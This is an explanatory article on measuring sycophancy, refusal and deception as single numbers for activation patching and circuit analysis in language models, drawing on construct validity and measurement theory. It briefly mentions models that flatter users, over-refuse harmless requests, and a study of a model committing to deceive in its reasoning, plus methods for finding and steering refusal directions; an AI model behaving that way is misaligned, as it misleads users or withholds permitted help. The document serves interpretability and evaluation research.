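# Measuring sycophancy, refusal and deception as single numbers for causal attribution in language models

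## Why causal attribution needs a single number

In research on language models, causal attribution means finding out which internal parts of a model cause a given behaviour. Researchers change one part while the model runs and compare the output with and without the change. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained neural networks through their internal computations. Much of it has dealt with small tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are" after a long subject. Researchers now apply the same methods to behaviours that matter for safety, such as refusal (declining a request, usually a harmful one), sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy) and deception (inducing a false belief in someone).

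Sycophancy, refusal and deception are constructs, the traits that a researcher wants to measure, as distinct from the numbers that stand for them. Causal attribution needs such a number because it can involve comparing more changes to a model than anyone could judge by reading the replies. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, for example, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) had 260,956 candidates to rank when they looked for the connections that support refusal in a model of about seven billion parameters. Each run of the model therefore has to produce a metric, a single number that stands for the construct, so that researchers can calculate the effect of a change by subtraction. The full procedure for turning the construct into the metric (the prompts, the number read off, and the way of averaging) is its operationalization.

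### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and eventually gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for being the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

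Between the first vector and the logits, the model keeps a running sum at every token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its own result to it. Two kinds of component add to the sum. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the last token assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings in a weighted mixture of what it reads there. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, also called feedforward blocks) work on one position at a time, passing its vector through a layer of nonlinear units called neurons. The numbers these components produce during a run are the model's activations.

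*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses the final logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original token vector. This is possible because everything enters the residual stream by addition. The terms cover only direct contributions, however. An early head may matter mainly because later heads use its output, and measuring that indirect influence requires an intervention.

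### Activation patching

The standard intervention starts from a contrast pair, two prompts meant to differ only in the thing under study. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A suitable metric is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The numbers below are invented for illustration.

1. Clean run: the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher saves its activations. The metric is 4.
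2. Corrupted run: the model processes the Louvre prompt. The metric is −2.
3. Patched run: the model processes the Louvre prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one attention head with the value saved from the clean run. The metric is now 1.

The normalized effect of that head is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = 0.5 .$$

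The patch has restored half of the difference between the runs. An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean value completely. The effect can also fall outside that range, for instance when a head works against the clean answer. Repeating the third step for every component gives an attribution map, the list of effect sizes that the study reports. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) applies the same formula to a less clear-cut behaviour, citing a source, by subtracting the logit of a full stop from that of an opening square bracket.

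Patching can also put corrupted activations into the clean run. This tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, whereas putting clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components that feed a third. If the third needs both inputs, restoring one has no effect, while breaking either one destroys the behaviour. If the third needs only one input, restoring either one restores the behaviour, while breaking one has no effect because the other is still intact. In both cases, a component that matters can score zero in one of the two tests.

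### Estimating the effects with gradients

Exact patching requires one forward pass for each component tested. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda (2023) proposed approximating the results for all components with two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients. Nanda estimated that this reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 when patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL, an older model, on a 100-token prompt.

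The estimate comes from a Taylor expansion. Let *a* be a component's activation in the corrupted run and *a* + δ its activation in the clean run, and treat the metric *M* as a function of that one activation, holding the prompt and the rest of the computation fixed. Then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \dots$$

The left side is the unnormalized effect that activation patching measures. Attribution patching keeps the first term on the right, the gradient multiplied by the change in activation, and drops the rest. *H*, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the metric curves, so the estimate is good where the metric changes almost linearly with the patch.

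Attribution patching's gradient-based estimates often differ from the effects measured by exact patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the two on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. Most of the error came from the layers downstream of the patched component. In one example from GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching and 27th by the estimate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) had already found a weak match for connections between components, with the estimates accounting for about a quarter of the variance in the exact scores (R² = 0.27). The errors tend to cluster in a few components. On GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*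 (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found 80% of the total error in four components. Gradient-based estimates are best used to shortlist components for exact patching, which is roughly how Nanda first presented the method.

Many studies score edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another's input. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. A known weakness is saturation. If the metric happens to be flat at the point where the gradient is taken, the edge scores near zero even though replacing its activation would move the metric a good deal. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by averaging gradients along a path between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, scores the edge from component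 *u* to component *v* as

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\right),$$

where *z* and *z′* are the clean and corrupted outputs of *u*, *x* and *x′* are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and the gradient is taken at the input of *v*. (Hanna and colleagues write it for a loss equal to −*M*, which flips the sign.) They settled on five steps. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, plain EAP failed to find a working set of edges until the set reached 1,000, a size at which EAP-IG had long since succeeded. Oddly, EAP-IG did not consistently come closer to the exact effect sizes. Its scores correlated better with them, and it was better at picking out the few edges on which performance depends. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, also found EAP-IG the best on average at locating circuits.

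### Faithfulness and necessity

A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. Ranking edges and keeping the top of the list produces a candidate, which then needs a test of its own, since edges scored one at a time may not work together. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu use two ratios, both taken over the full difference between the runs, $D = M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}$:

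$$F=\frac{M_{\text{only}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}{D}, \quad N=\frac{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{ablated}}}{D}.$$

$M_{\text{only}}$ is the metric on a run where the edges in the circuit carry clean activations and all others carry corrupted ones. $M_{\text{ablated}}$ is the metric when the circuit's edges carry corrupted activations and all others carry clean ones. Faithfulness, *F*, is the share of the clean-to-corrupted difference that the circuit recovers on its own, and necessity, *N*, is the share that disappears without it. A circuit counts as faithful if *F* is at least 85%, a threshold that follows Hanna and colleagues.

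The circuit sufficient for a task can be much larger than the set of edges whose corruption disrupts it. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether things are living or lifeless, corrupting just 20 top-ranked edges pushed faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models tested, although the circuits sufficient for the task were often large.

A circuit can score high on both ratios without being specific to the behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built circuits for six tasks in five models, then disabled each task's circuit and tested the model on the other tasks. For circuits made of heads and MLPs and found with EAP-IG, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. Much of such a circuit consists of components that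 the model needs for nearly any task. The same could be true of a "refusal circuit", and neither *F* nor *N* would show it.

### Trait directions and steering

Studies of refusal and sycophancy often work with a direction in activation space as well as with components. The usual way to find one is a difference in means. The researcher records activations at one layer for a set of runs that show the trait and a set that do not, averages each set, subtracts, and scales the result to length one:

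$$v=\frac{\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}}{\lVert\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}\rVert}.$$

For refusal, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu took the averages over 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Character traits require more setup. The pipeline in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a model five pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite, and asks it 240 questions under each instruction. This produces 2,400 replies per trait, and the researchers filter these before averaging the activations.

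The size of an activation *h* along this trait direction is its coordinate, $v^{\top}h$. Steering changes this coordinate during a run, either by adding a multiple of the direction ($h + \alpha v$) or by removing the component along it ($h - (v^{\top}h)\,v$). If replies change, the direction has causal influence over the behaviour. That doesn't establish that the model relies on the direction without steering, a distinction central to Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's study. Directions other than the difference in means can also work. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compares the difference in means with two other kinds of refusal vector. The vectors point in different directions (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, where 1 would be identical), yet the smaller circuits that carry their effects overlap with the larger ones by about 90% or more.

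Patching can use a steered and an unsteered run in place of the clean and corrupted runs. It can also use the coordinate along the steering direction as its metric. Attribution then finds the components that write to that direction, but does not yet show whether they affect the reply.

### What the metric has to be

These procedures need one real number per run because every formula above subtracts one run's value from another's. The number must also be defined on both runs and differ between them, or the denominator is undefined or zero. Whether the model abandons its correct first answer when the user objects is a natural measure of sycophancy, but it is undefined on a run where the first answer was wrong.

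Attribution patching and EAP-IG also require the metric to be differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in an activation produces a proportionate change in the number. A rating of a finished reply is not usable with these methods, because the model writes a reply by picking one token after another, and a tiny change in an activation either leaves every pick the same or changes one of them. The gradient is therefore zero or does not exist. Exact patching can use such ratings, but this requires generating and rating new text for every component. Plain EAP also needs a metric whose gradient is not zero on the clean run. A metric that measures how far the output distribution has moved from the clean one, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at its minimum on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero for every edge. Hanna and colleagues could use it only because EAP-IG takes gradients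 at other points on the path.

The metric should also reflect partial changes, because usually many components contribute and none decides the outcome alone. In the Colosseum example, a patch that moves the metric from −2 to −0.5 has restored a quarter of the difference, but the model still prefers "Paris", so a count of correct answers would not change. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous metrics for exploration for this reason. However, a patch that simply damages the model can also shrink its preference for the wrong answer, which a continuous metric would show as partial success. *Test, then Route* (2026) reports both kinds of metric, and counts an answer as flipped only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability.

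### Three places where the construct can slip

A number can meet all these conditions and still measure the wrong thing. The problem can come from the contrast pair, the number read off, or the averaging.

Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. If the prompts are "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation, the map shows where the model stores the language of the prompt. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. Results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared swapping a subject for a similar one with adding random noise to its token vectors. In a test of factual recall, the effect with noise peaked at two to five times the effect with swapping, in layers where swapping showed no clear peak. Pairs for refusal are harder to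 build than pairs for landmarks, because harmful and harmless requests tend to differ in topic and wording too, and the map will include components that respond to those differences.

The number always measures only a small part of the behaviour. It may be a difference between two logits, the log-odds that the reply opens with a refusal, a coordinate or a rating, and any of these can change while the behaviour stays the same. Researchers who look at one token also miss what the model writes after it.

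Averaging gets the least attention. Studies average over prompts, token positions and sometimes whole replies. Done well, this removes noise. Nanda found that GPT-2 small had a fixed bias toward "John" over "Mary" worth about a third of the logit difference under study, which cancels if each prompt also appears with the names exchanged. But averages can also describe a mechanism that few individual runs share. Li and Subramani measured how much of each example's circuit came from components that recur in at least half of the examples. The median was 88.6% when the units were heads and MLPs, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons. Summing over positions similarly hides differences between tokens. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deceptive reasoning, sums attributions over every token of the sentence in which the model commits to deceiving, because its method locates the sentence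 but not a particular word within it.

The order of averaging and normalizing also affects the result. Suppose the clean and corrupted runs differ by 6 on one contrast pair and by 0.5 on another, and a patch restores 3 of the first difference and all 0.5 of the second. Normalizing each pair's effect and then averaging gives 0.75. Summing the effects and dividing by the summed differences gives 0.54, because the pair on which the model hardly showed the behaviour then counts for less than the pair on which the behaviour was strong.

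## Two tests for a metric: construct validity and representational measurement

Two theories address different parts of the question of whether a number measures a trait. Construct validity, which psychologists developed for mental tests in the 1950s, concerns whether a score reflects the trait it is named after. Representational measurement theory concerns whether it is meaningful to do arithmetic on the scores, such as when researchers normalize a patching effect by subtracting one score from another, dividing by a third score and averaging the results.

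### Nomological networks

Psychologists had long judged a test by how well it predicted a criterion, an outcome they already accepted as the thing of interest, such as success in a job. A trait like anxiety has no such outcome. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposes another way to validate tests of such traits. Its example of "compulsive rigidity" shows why expert ratings don't solve the problem. A psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A test that records whether patients count the dots in a figure may sample rigidity just as well, so it would be arbitrary to judge the test by the psychiatrist's rating. It would be similarly arbitrary to judge a sycophancy metric by its agreement with a judge model, a language model that rates replies.

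Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the system of laws in which it occurs. These laws, which may be statistical, can relate observable quantities to each other, constructs to observable quantities, or constructs to other constructs. At least some must involve something observable, so that predictions can fail. To validate a test, researchers add to the network the claim that the test measures the construct, then check the predictions that follow.

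Suppose, in their example, that scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation alone does not show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition, which could also make students sweat at the news. If X also correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, the pattern is one that the theory of anxiety predicts and the ambition explanation does not. If a prediction fails, however, the problem may be in the test, the other measure or the theory, and the correlation doesn't show which.

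Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a matter of degree and show how to put bounds on it. The square of a correlation is the share of variance two measures have in common. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition is not part of creativity, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant and at most 84% can reflect creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, 36% is a lower bound, though a tentative one because the test and the task may share something other than creativity. Similarly, a refusal metric's correlation with prompt length puts an upper bound on how much of its variance can reflect refusal.

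Experiments can also provide evidence of a metric's validity. The score should rise when researchers induce the trait, but not when they change something irrelevant. For example, researchers can instruct a language model to flatter the user and check whether its sycophancy score rises. This test is weak by itself because the instruction probably also changes the reply's tone and length.

All this requires people to agree on the network. If one psychologist means only open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes suppressed hostility, the same results can convince the second that a test is valid and the first that it isn't. People can disagree about sycophancy in the same way, since it can mean abandoning a correct answer or praising a poor essay. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have tested such networks, so nobody knows how valid many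 popular measures are.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this into a procedure. They describe every test as a trait-method unit, which combines content meant to capture a trait with a way of collecting answers that could also be used for other traits. Both affect the scores, so two questionnaires may agree because they share a trait or because they share a format, and a single correlation cannot separate the two. A researcher therefore needs to measure at least two traits with at least two methods and correlate every measure with every other.

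One of their examples is a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated each other and took a word-association test. These are the correlations for two of the traits. The values in brackets are reliabilities, meaning how closely two measurements of the same trait by the same method agree.

| | Courtesy (peers) | Honesty (peers) | Courtesy (word test) | Honesty (word test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy (peers) | (.82) | | | |
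| Honesty (peers) | .74 | (.80) | | |
| Courtesy (word test) | .13 | .14 | (.28) | |
| Honesty (word test) | .06 | .12 | .27 | (.38) |

The pupils whom their classmates rated as courteous were mostly the ones rated as honest (.74). But the two measures of courtesy hardly agreed (.13), and one of them agreed slightly better with a measure of honesty (.14). The peer ratings seem to capture some general impression of a child. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a table:

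1. Different methods of measuring one trait agree clearly. This is convergent evidence.
2. They agree more than measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They agree more than measures of different traits that share a method.
4. The traits relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

Requirements 2 to 4 supply discriminant evidence, and many measures in the studies that Campbell and Fiske collected failed them. In one study, people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses correlated at .64 in interviews. This correlation does not establish a general attitude to authority, because attitudes to peers correlated just as highly with both in the same interviews, and a checklist of attitudes to bosses did not agree with the interviews about bosses (−.10).

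The methods also have to be independent. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between the most similar methods and validity is agreement between the most different ones. If two logit differences use the same prompts and slightly different answer tokens, even close agreement between them is mostly evidence of reliability.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one claims to measure, and tested whether benchmarks in the same group rank the models similarly. They dropped eight benchmarks on which the models barely differed or formatting problems distorted the ranking. Refusal benchmarks agreed only weakly with one another, with some correlations near or below zero. In a regression on benchmarks for reasoning,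 comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified formats only by whether a judge model did the scoring, a shared concept no longer predicted similar rankings. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked the models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the refusal benchmarks that use free replies.

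Desai and colleagues do not take the weak agreement as proof that the benchmarks are bad, since refusal may have several dimensions that need not rise and fall together. In that case, the mistake is treating refusal as one trait. They found that statistical models with separate traits for refusal and over-refusal predicted the answers better than a model with one shared trait. This result is less secure than it looks. Language models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, but the shared-trait model cannot represent an inverse relationship between benchmark scores unless researchers first reverse one benchmark's scores. Without that step, a single tendency to refuse everything would look like two traits.

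Two refusal metrics might rank 53 models identically and still respond differently when a researcher patches an attention head within one of those models. An attribution study therefore needs metrics that agree under the interventions it uses. The multitrait-multimethod table can hold attribution maps as well as test scores. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (2026) reports that more elaborate statistical versions of the table often fail to converge on a solution and leave traits and methods hard to tell apart.

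### Interpretations and causes

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score rather than to the test. In this unified view, content, correlations and social consequences are all evidence of how well the facts support what people infer from the score. Michael Kane later recast validation as an argument in which each inference needs its own support. A logit difference could then be a valid measure of which of two prompts makes a model more likely to agree, without supporting the claim that a particular attention head makes the model sycophantic.

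In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) rejected both this view and the emphasis on correlations. They say a test is valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the score. For example, a bathroom scale's readings correlate with height because taller people tend to be heavier. But weight causes the readings, so on this account the scale measures weight, however strong the correlation with height.

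Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers whether causal attribution supports this account, since researchers who patch activations study causes directly, but finds the evidence too weak. Interpretability research has found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers. Freiesleben wants robust links between internal structures and complex behaviour before granting that a model has an attribute such as reasoning. The argument also risks being circular. Every metric depends on some components, so finding the components that move a "sycophancy" metric does not show that they carry sycophancy.

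Freiesleben criticizes Messick and Kane's approach for giving little help in deciding what the construct is, which is the main difficulty with traits like reasoning or morality. That leaves the nomological network as the best available framework. It doesn't require assuming that the model has internal attributes, and it turns the meaning of a term into statistical constraints that results can violate. Networks are also easier to build for language models than for people, because the same model can take any number of tests. The weak point is the source of the network. Freiesleben would start from human psychology, so that words keep their ordinary meaning, and accepts that the relations may differ in models. Refusal and deception lack a theory as mature as psychologists' theory of reasoning, so a researcher has to write most of the network from scratch.

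For attribution studies, combining a nomological network with interventions seems most workable. The network specifies what a sycophancy metric should and should not respond to, and interventions can test those predictions causally without first settling whether sycophancy is a real attribute of the model.

### Validity in machine learning research

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this vocabulary to research on algorithmic fairness in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They treat quantities such as a defendant's risk of reoffending as unobservable constructs, and trace many harms to a mismatch between the construct and its operationalization. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, credits them with showing that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated target. Caban also argues that, in evaluations of AI agents, agreement among raters does not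 correct a distorted record of what an agent did. Similarly, if several judge models all labeled politeness as sycophancy, their labels would agree closely despite being wrong.

Benchmark designers have adopted these standards only in part. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, "harmlessness" being an example. Some 53% offered any evidence of validity, 35% compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and only 16% reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test. (A second reviewer checked 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately with the first, so the figures are approximate.)

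Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had a language model rate 16,108 test items on how much each one demands of 18 abilities and other dimensions. Many benchmarks did not cover the full range of difficulty for the ability they were meant to measure, and they also demanded other abilities. Bean and colleagues advise designers to measure the intended phenomenon and nothing else. In an attribution study, this advice applies first to the contrast pair.

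### Length and the representation of relations

In *Validity and Truth* (2003), Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh note that a validity claim, such as "scores on this test measure that attribute", depends on what "measure" means. The strictest definition comes from the representational theory of measurement, which Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out in *Foundations of Measurement* (from 1971). In this theory, measuring means assigning numbers to things so that relations among the numbers match relations among the things.

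Length is the standard example, and Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, explain the theory with it. Take a set of rods. Anyone can lay two rods side by side and see whether *a* is at least as long as *b*, written $a \succeq b$. This is an empirical relation, one that people can check without numbers. They can also lay two rods end to end, an operation called concatenation and written $a \circ b$. A scale $\varphi$ assigns each rod a number such that

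$$a \succeq b \iff \varphi(a) \ge \varphi(b), \qquad \varphi(a\circ b)=\varphi(a)+\varphi(b).$$

A map that preserves structure in this way is a homomorphism. Two rods may receive the same number if they are equally long. In practice, someone picks a short rod as the unit and counts how many copies, laid end to end, match the length of the rod being measured.

Whether such a scale exists depends on how the rods behave. A representation theorem states conditions, called axioms, under which a scale exists. For rods these axioms are true, but they could have been false. The comparison has to be transitive, for instance, so that if *a* is longer than *b* and *b* is longer than *c*, then *a* is longer than *c*. Adding equal rods to two others must not reverse their order, and enough copies of a short rod must together be longer than any long one.

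A uniqueness theorem then states how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers. For length, any two scales that satisfy the equations above differ only by a positive factor, as metres and yards do. The theorem assumes the form of the equations. If people recorded $e^n$ for a rod of *n* units, laying rods end to end would correspond to multiplying the numbers, and the record would contain the same information.

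Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes building measures of AI from relations such as "is at least as capable as". For sycophancy the relation would be "is at least as sycophantic as", but it is unclear whether this relation can rank all replies. One reply may flatter the user and keep to the facts, while another is curt but abandons a correct answer. If people cannot say which is more sycophantic, no single number represents their judgements.

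### Scale types and meaningful statements

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the transformations that preserve their information. The table lists his four types with examples from Ferrante and colleagues.

| Scale type | Permitted transformations | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | which things are alike | country |
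| Ordinal | any increasing function | order | sweetness grades of sparkling wine |
| Interval | $\varphi' = \alpha\varphi + \beta$, with $\alpha>0$ | ratios of differences | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | $\varphi' = \alpha\varphi$, with $\alpha>0$ | ratios | length |

A statement is meaningful, in the technical sense, if no permitted transformation of the scale changes whether it is true. The statement "a Chihuahua is three times as tall as a Great Dane" is meaningful because it is false whether height is measured in metres or feet. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, compare five temperatures from Paris with five from Rome. Paris has the lower arithmetic mean in both Celsius (10.4 against 11.2) and Fahrenheit. However, the order of the geometric means, which are calculated by multiplying the values,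 depends on the scale. Paris has the higher one in Celsius but the lower one in Fahrenheit, so comparing geometric means of temperatures on these scales is meaningless.

The normalized patching effect is a ratio of differences, so it requires an interval scale. In the Colosseum example, the clean, corrupted and patched values were 4, −2 and 1, and the effect was 0.5. Doubling every value and adding 10 gives 18, 6 and 12, and the effect is still 0.5. Now suppose the same three values came from a sycophancy metric that is only ordinal, so that higher means more sycophantic but the distances between values have no meaning. Cubing the values is then permitted because it keeps their order. It gives 64, −8 and 1, and the effect drops to 9/72 = 0.125. For such a metric, statements like "this head restores half the difference" or "this circuit is 85% faithful" can be true or false depending on which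 permitted scale is used.

Rankings of components are safer. On a single contrast pair, no increasing transformation of the metric can change which of two heads has the larger effect, but it can change the ranking when effects are averaged over pairs. Suppose two contrast pairs both have a clean value of 4 and a corrupted value of −2. Patching head A gives 2 on both pairs, while patching head B gives 3 on one pair and 0 on the other. The average normalized effects are 0.67 for A and 0.58 for B. If the metric values are cubed before the effects are computed, the averages are 0.22 for A and 0.30 for B, so B ranks above A.

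### The dispute over averaging

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have argued at length about whether such averages are legitimate. A common metric, reciprocal rank, is 1 if the first relevant result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Moving that result from second place to first adds 0.5 to the score, but moving it from third to second adds only about 0.17. Studies routinely average these scores over many searches.

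Ferrante and colleagues argue that reciprocal rank and most other popular metrics in the field are not interval scales, so their means should not be compared. They propose listing all possible result pages, sorting them by the metric, and using each page's position in the sorted list as its new score, which makes the steps between scores equal. Recomputing the results of several standard evaluations this way changed, on average, about a quarter of the decisions about which systems differ significantly.

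Alistair Moffat objected that a metric is an interval scale if its numbers match how useful each page is to some group of users, and that the available values need not be evenly spaced. People average salaries even though salary grades are unevenly spaced. Replacing the metric's values with ranks would distort a sound measure of usefulness and would not fix an unsound one. In their reply, Ferrante and colleagues appeal to the solvability axiom. Roughly, it requires that whenever one interval is larger than another, some object marks off the smaller interval inside the larger one. On their reading, this rules out uneven steps.

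The two sides are partly arguing about different things, building a scale and measuring with it. Equal steps matter for building one. If people can only compare the gaps between three objects, and the first gap is smaller than the second, then the values 0, 1 and 3 fit as well as 0, 1 and 2.5, so the spacing is arbitrary. Comparisons with objects in between would fix the spacing. Once the scale exists, the things measured with it can lie anywhere on it, as the temperatures from Paris do. Moffat's salaries pose no problem because dollars already have a scale. Reciprocal rank has no such scale unless someone shows that users gain three times as much from a move from second to first place as from third to second. A plausible story about users does not show this. Using ranks instead does not solve the problem, because their steps are equal by construction, whether or not the steps in usefulness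 are equal. Ferrante and colleagues grant that their procedure does not make a metric a better measure of usefulness.

Moffat also cites the statistician Frederic Lord's line that numbers "don't remember where they came from". In Lord's 1953 story, a vending machine hands out football shirt numbers, which are only labels. When the first-year students complain that theirs are too low, a statistician averages the numbers anyway and shows that the complaint is justified. Ferrante and colleagues report that Scholten and Borsboom later replied that the averages describe the machine's bias, which does have an interval scale, and not the players.

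In attribution studies, the mean logit difference is a reasonable measure of how strongly a model prefers one token to another. To read it as an amount of sycophancy, a researcher must assume that equal steps in the logit difference represent equal steps in sycophancy. Even an ordinary increasing transformation, such as turning logits into probabilities, changes which steps are equal. Researchers without evidence for the assumption can at least recompute the attribution map on a transformed metric to see which conclusions depend on that assumption.

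### Quantity without concatenation

We can lay two equal rods end to end to get twice the length, but we cannot combine two sycophantic replies to get one that is twice as sycophantic. In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that measurement does not always need such an operation. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, starts from two factors that jointly affect an outcome and uses only the order of the outcomes.

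Suppose researchers vary how strongly a user insists on a wrong answer (levels *a*, *b*, *c*) and how obscure the question is (levels *p*, *q*, *r*), and can say only which combinations make a model give in more. They want scales *f* and *g* such that

$$(a,p)\succeq(b,q) \iff f(a)+g(p)\ \ge\ f(b)+g(q).$$

Such scales can exist only if the order meets certain conditions, including independence and double cancellation. Independence means that if strong insistence works better than mild insistence on easy questions, it must not work worse on obscure ones. Double cancellation means that if $(a,q)\succeq(b,p)$ and $(b,r)\succeq(c,q)$, then $(a,r)\succeq(c,p)$. This follows from writing both premises as sums and adding them, since *f*(*b*) and *g*(*q*) cancel, leaving $f(a)+g(r)\ge f(c)+g(p)$. If both conditions hold for all levels, along with solvability and the condition that no difference is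 infinitely large compared with another, then *f* and *g* exist and are interval scales with a common unit. If the order violates independence or double cancellation, no increasing transformation of the outcome will make the two factors additive.

The psychologist Joel Michell used this possibility of failure to attack his field. From 1997 onward, he argued that measuring a trait involves two tasks. The scientific task is to find out whether the trait is a quantity, with differences that stand in ratios to one another. The instrumental task is to build a device that measures it. He said psychologists had skipped the scientific task and gone straight to building tests, and that Stevens's broad definition of measurement, the assignment of numerals according to a rule, let them overlook the omission. They could have used conjoint measurement to check whether traits were quantities, but few had.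 Michell later called psychometrics a pathological science, meaning one that accepts a hypothesis without seriously testing it and conceals that fact.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that psychologists do test the hypothesis, as part of larger statistical models. In the Rasch model, the log-odds that a person answers a question correctly equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty,

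$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta-b,$$

which has the additive form of conjoint measurement. If the model fits badly, something in it is wrong, possibly the assumption of quantity. Scientists in every field test hypotheses in bundles like this. Michell answered that the model gets its distances from its assumptions about error. If people answered without any randomness, each would get every question below their ability right and every question above it wrong, and the data would contain only an order. Desai and colleagues used a model of this type for their comparison of benchmarks, so the objection applies to the abilities that it estimates.

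Another reply draws on the history of the thermometer, which Cronbach and Meehl tell for a different purpose. People first trusted mercury because it roughly agreed with their sense of heat. They kept using it because it made the laws of melting points and gases simpler, and the theory that explained why came later. Measurement can thus begin before anyone has proved that the attribute is quantitative. This history supports using a scale provisionally, but the thermometer was justified by laws that could have turned out to be false, and sycophancy metrics have no comparable laws so far.

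Michell's objection applies most strongly to claims about amounts. Many claims require only an order, such as the claim that a patch makes a model less sycophantic on a given prompt. Conjoint tests are also easier to run on language models than on people, because a researcher can test the same model on every combination of factors as often as necessary, without fatigue or practice affecting the answers.

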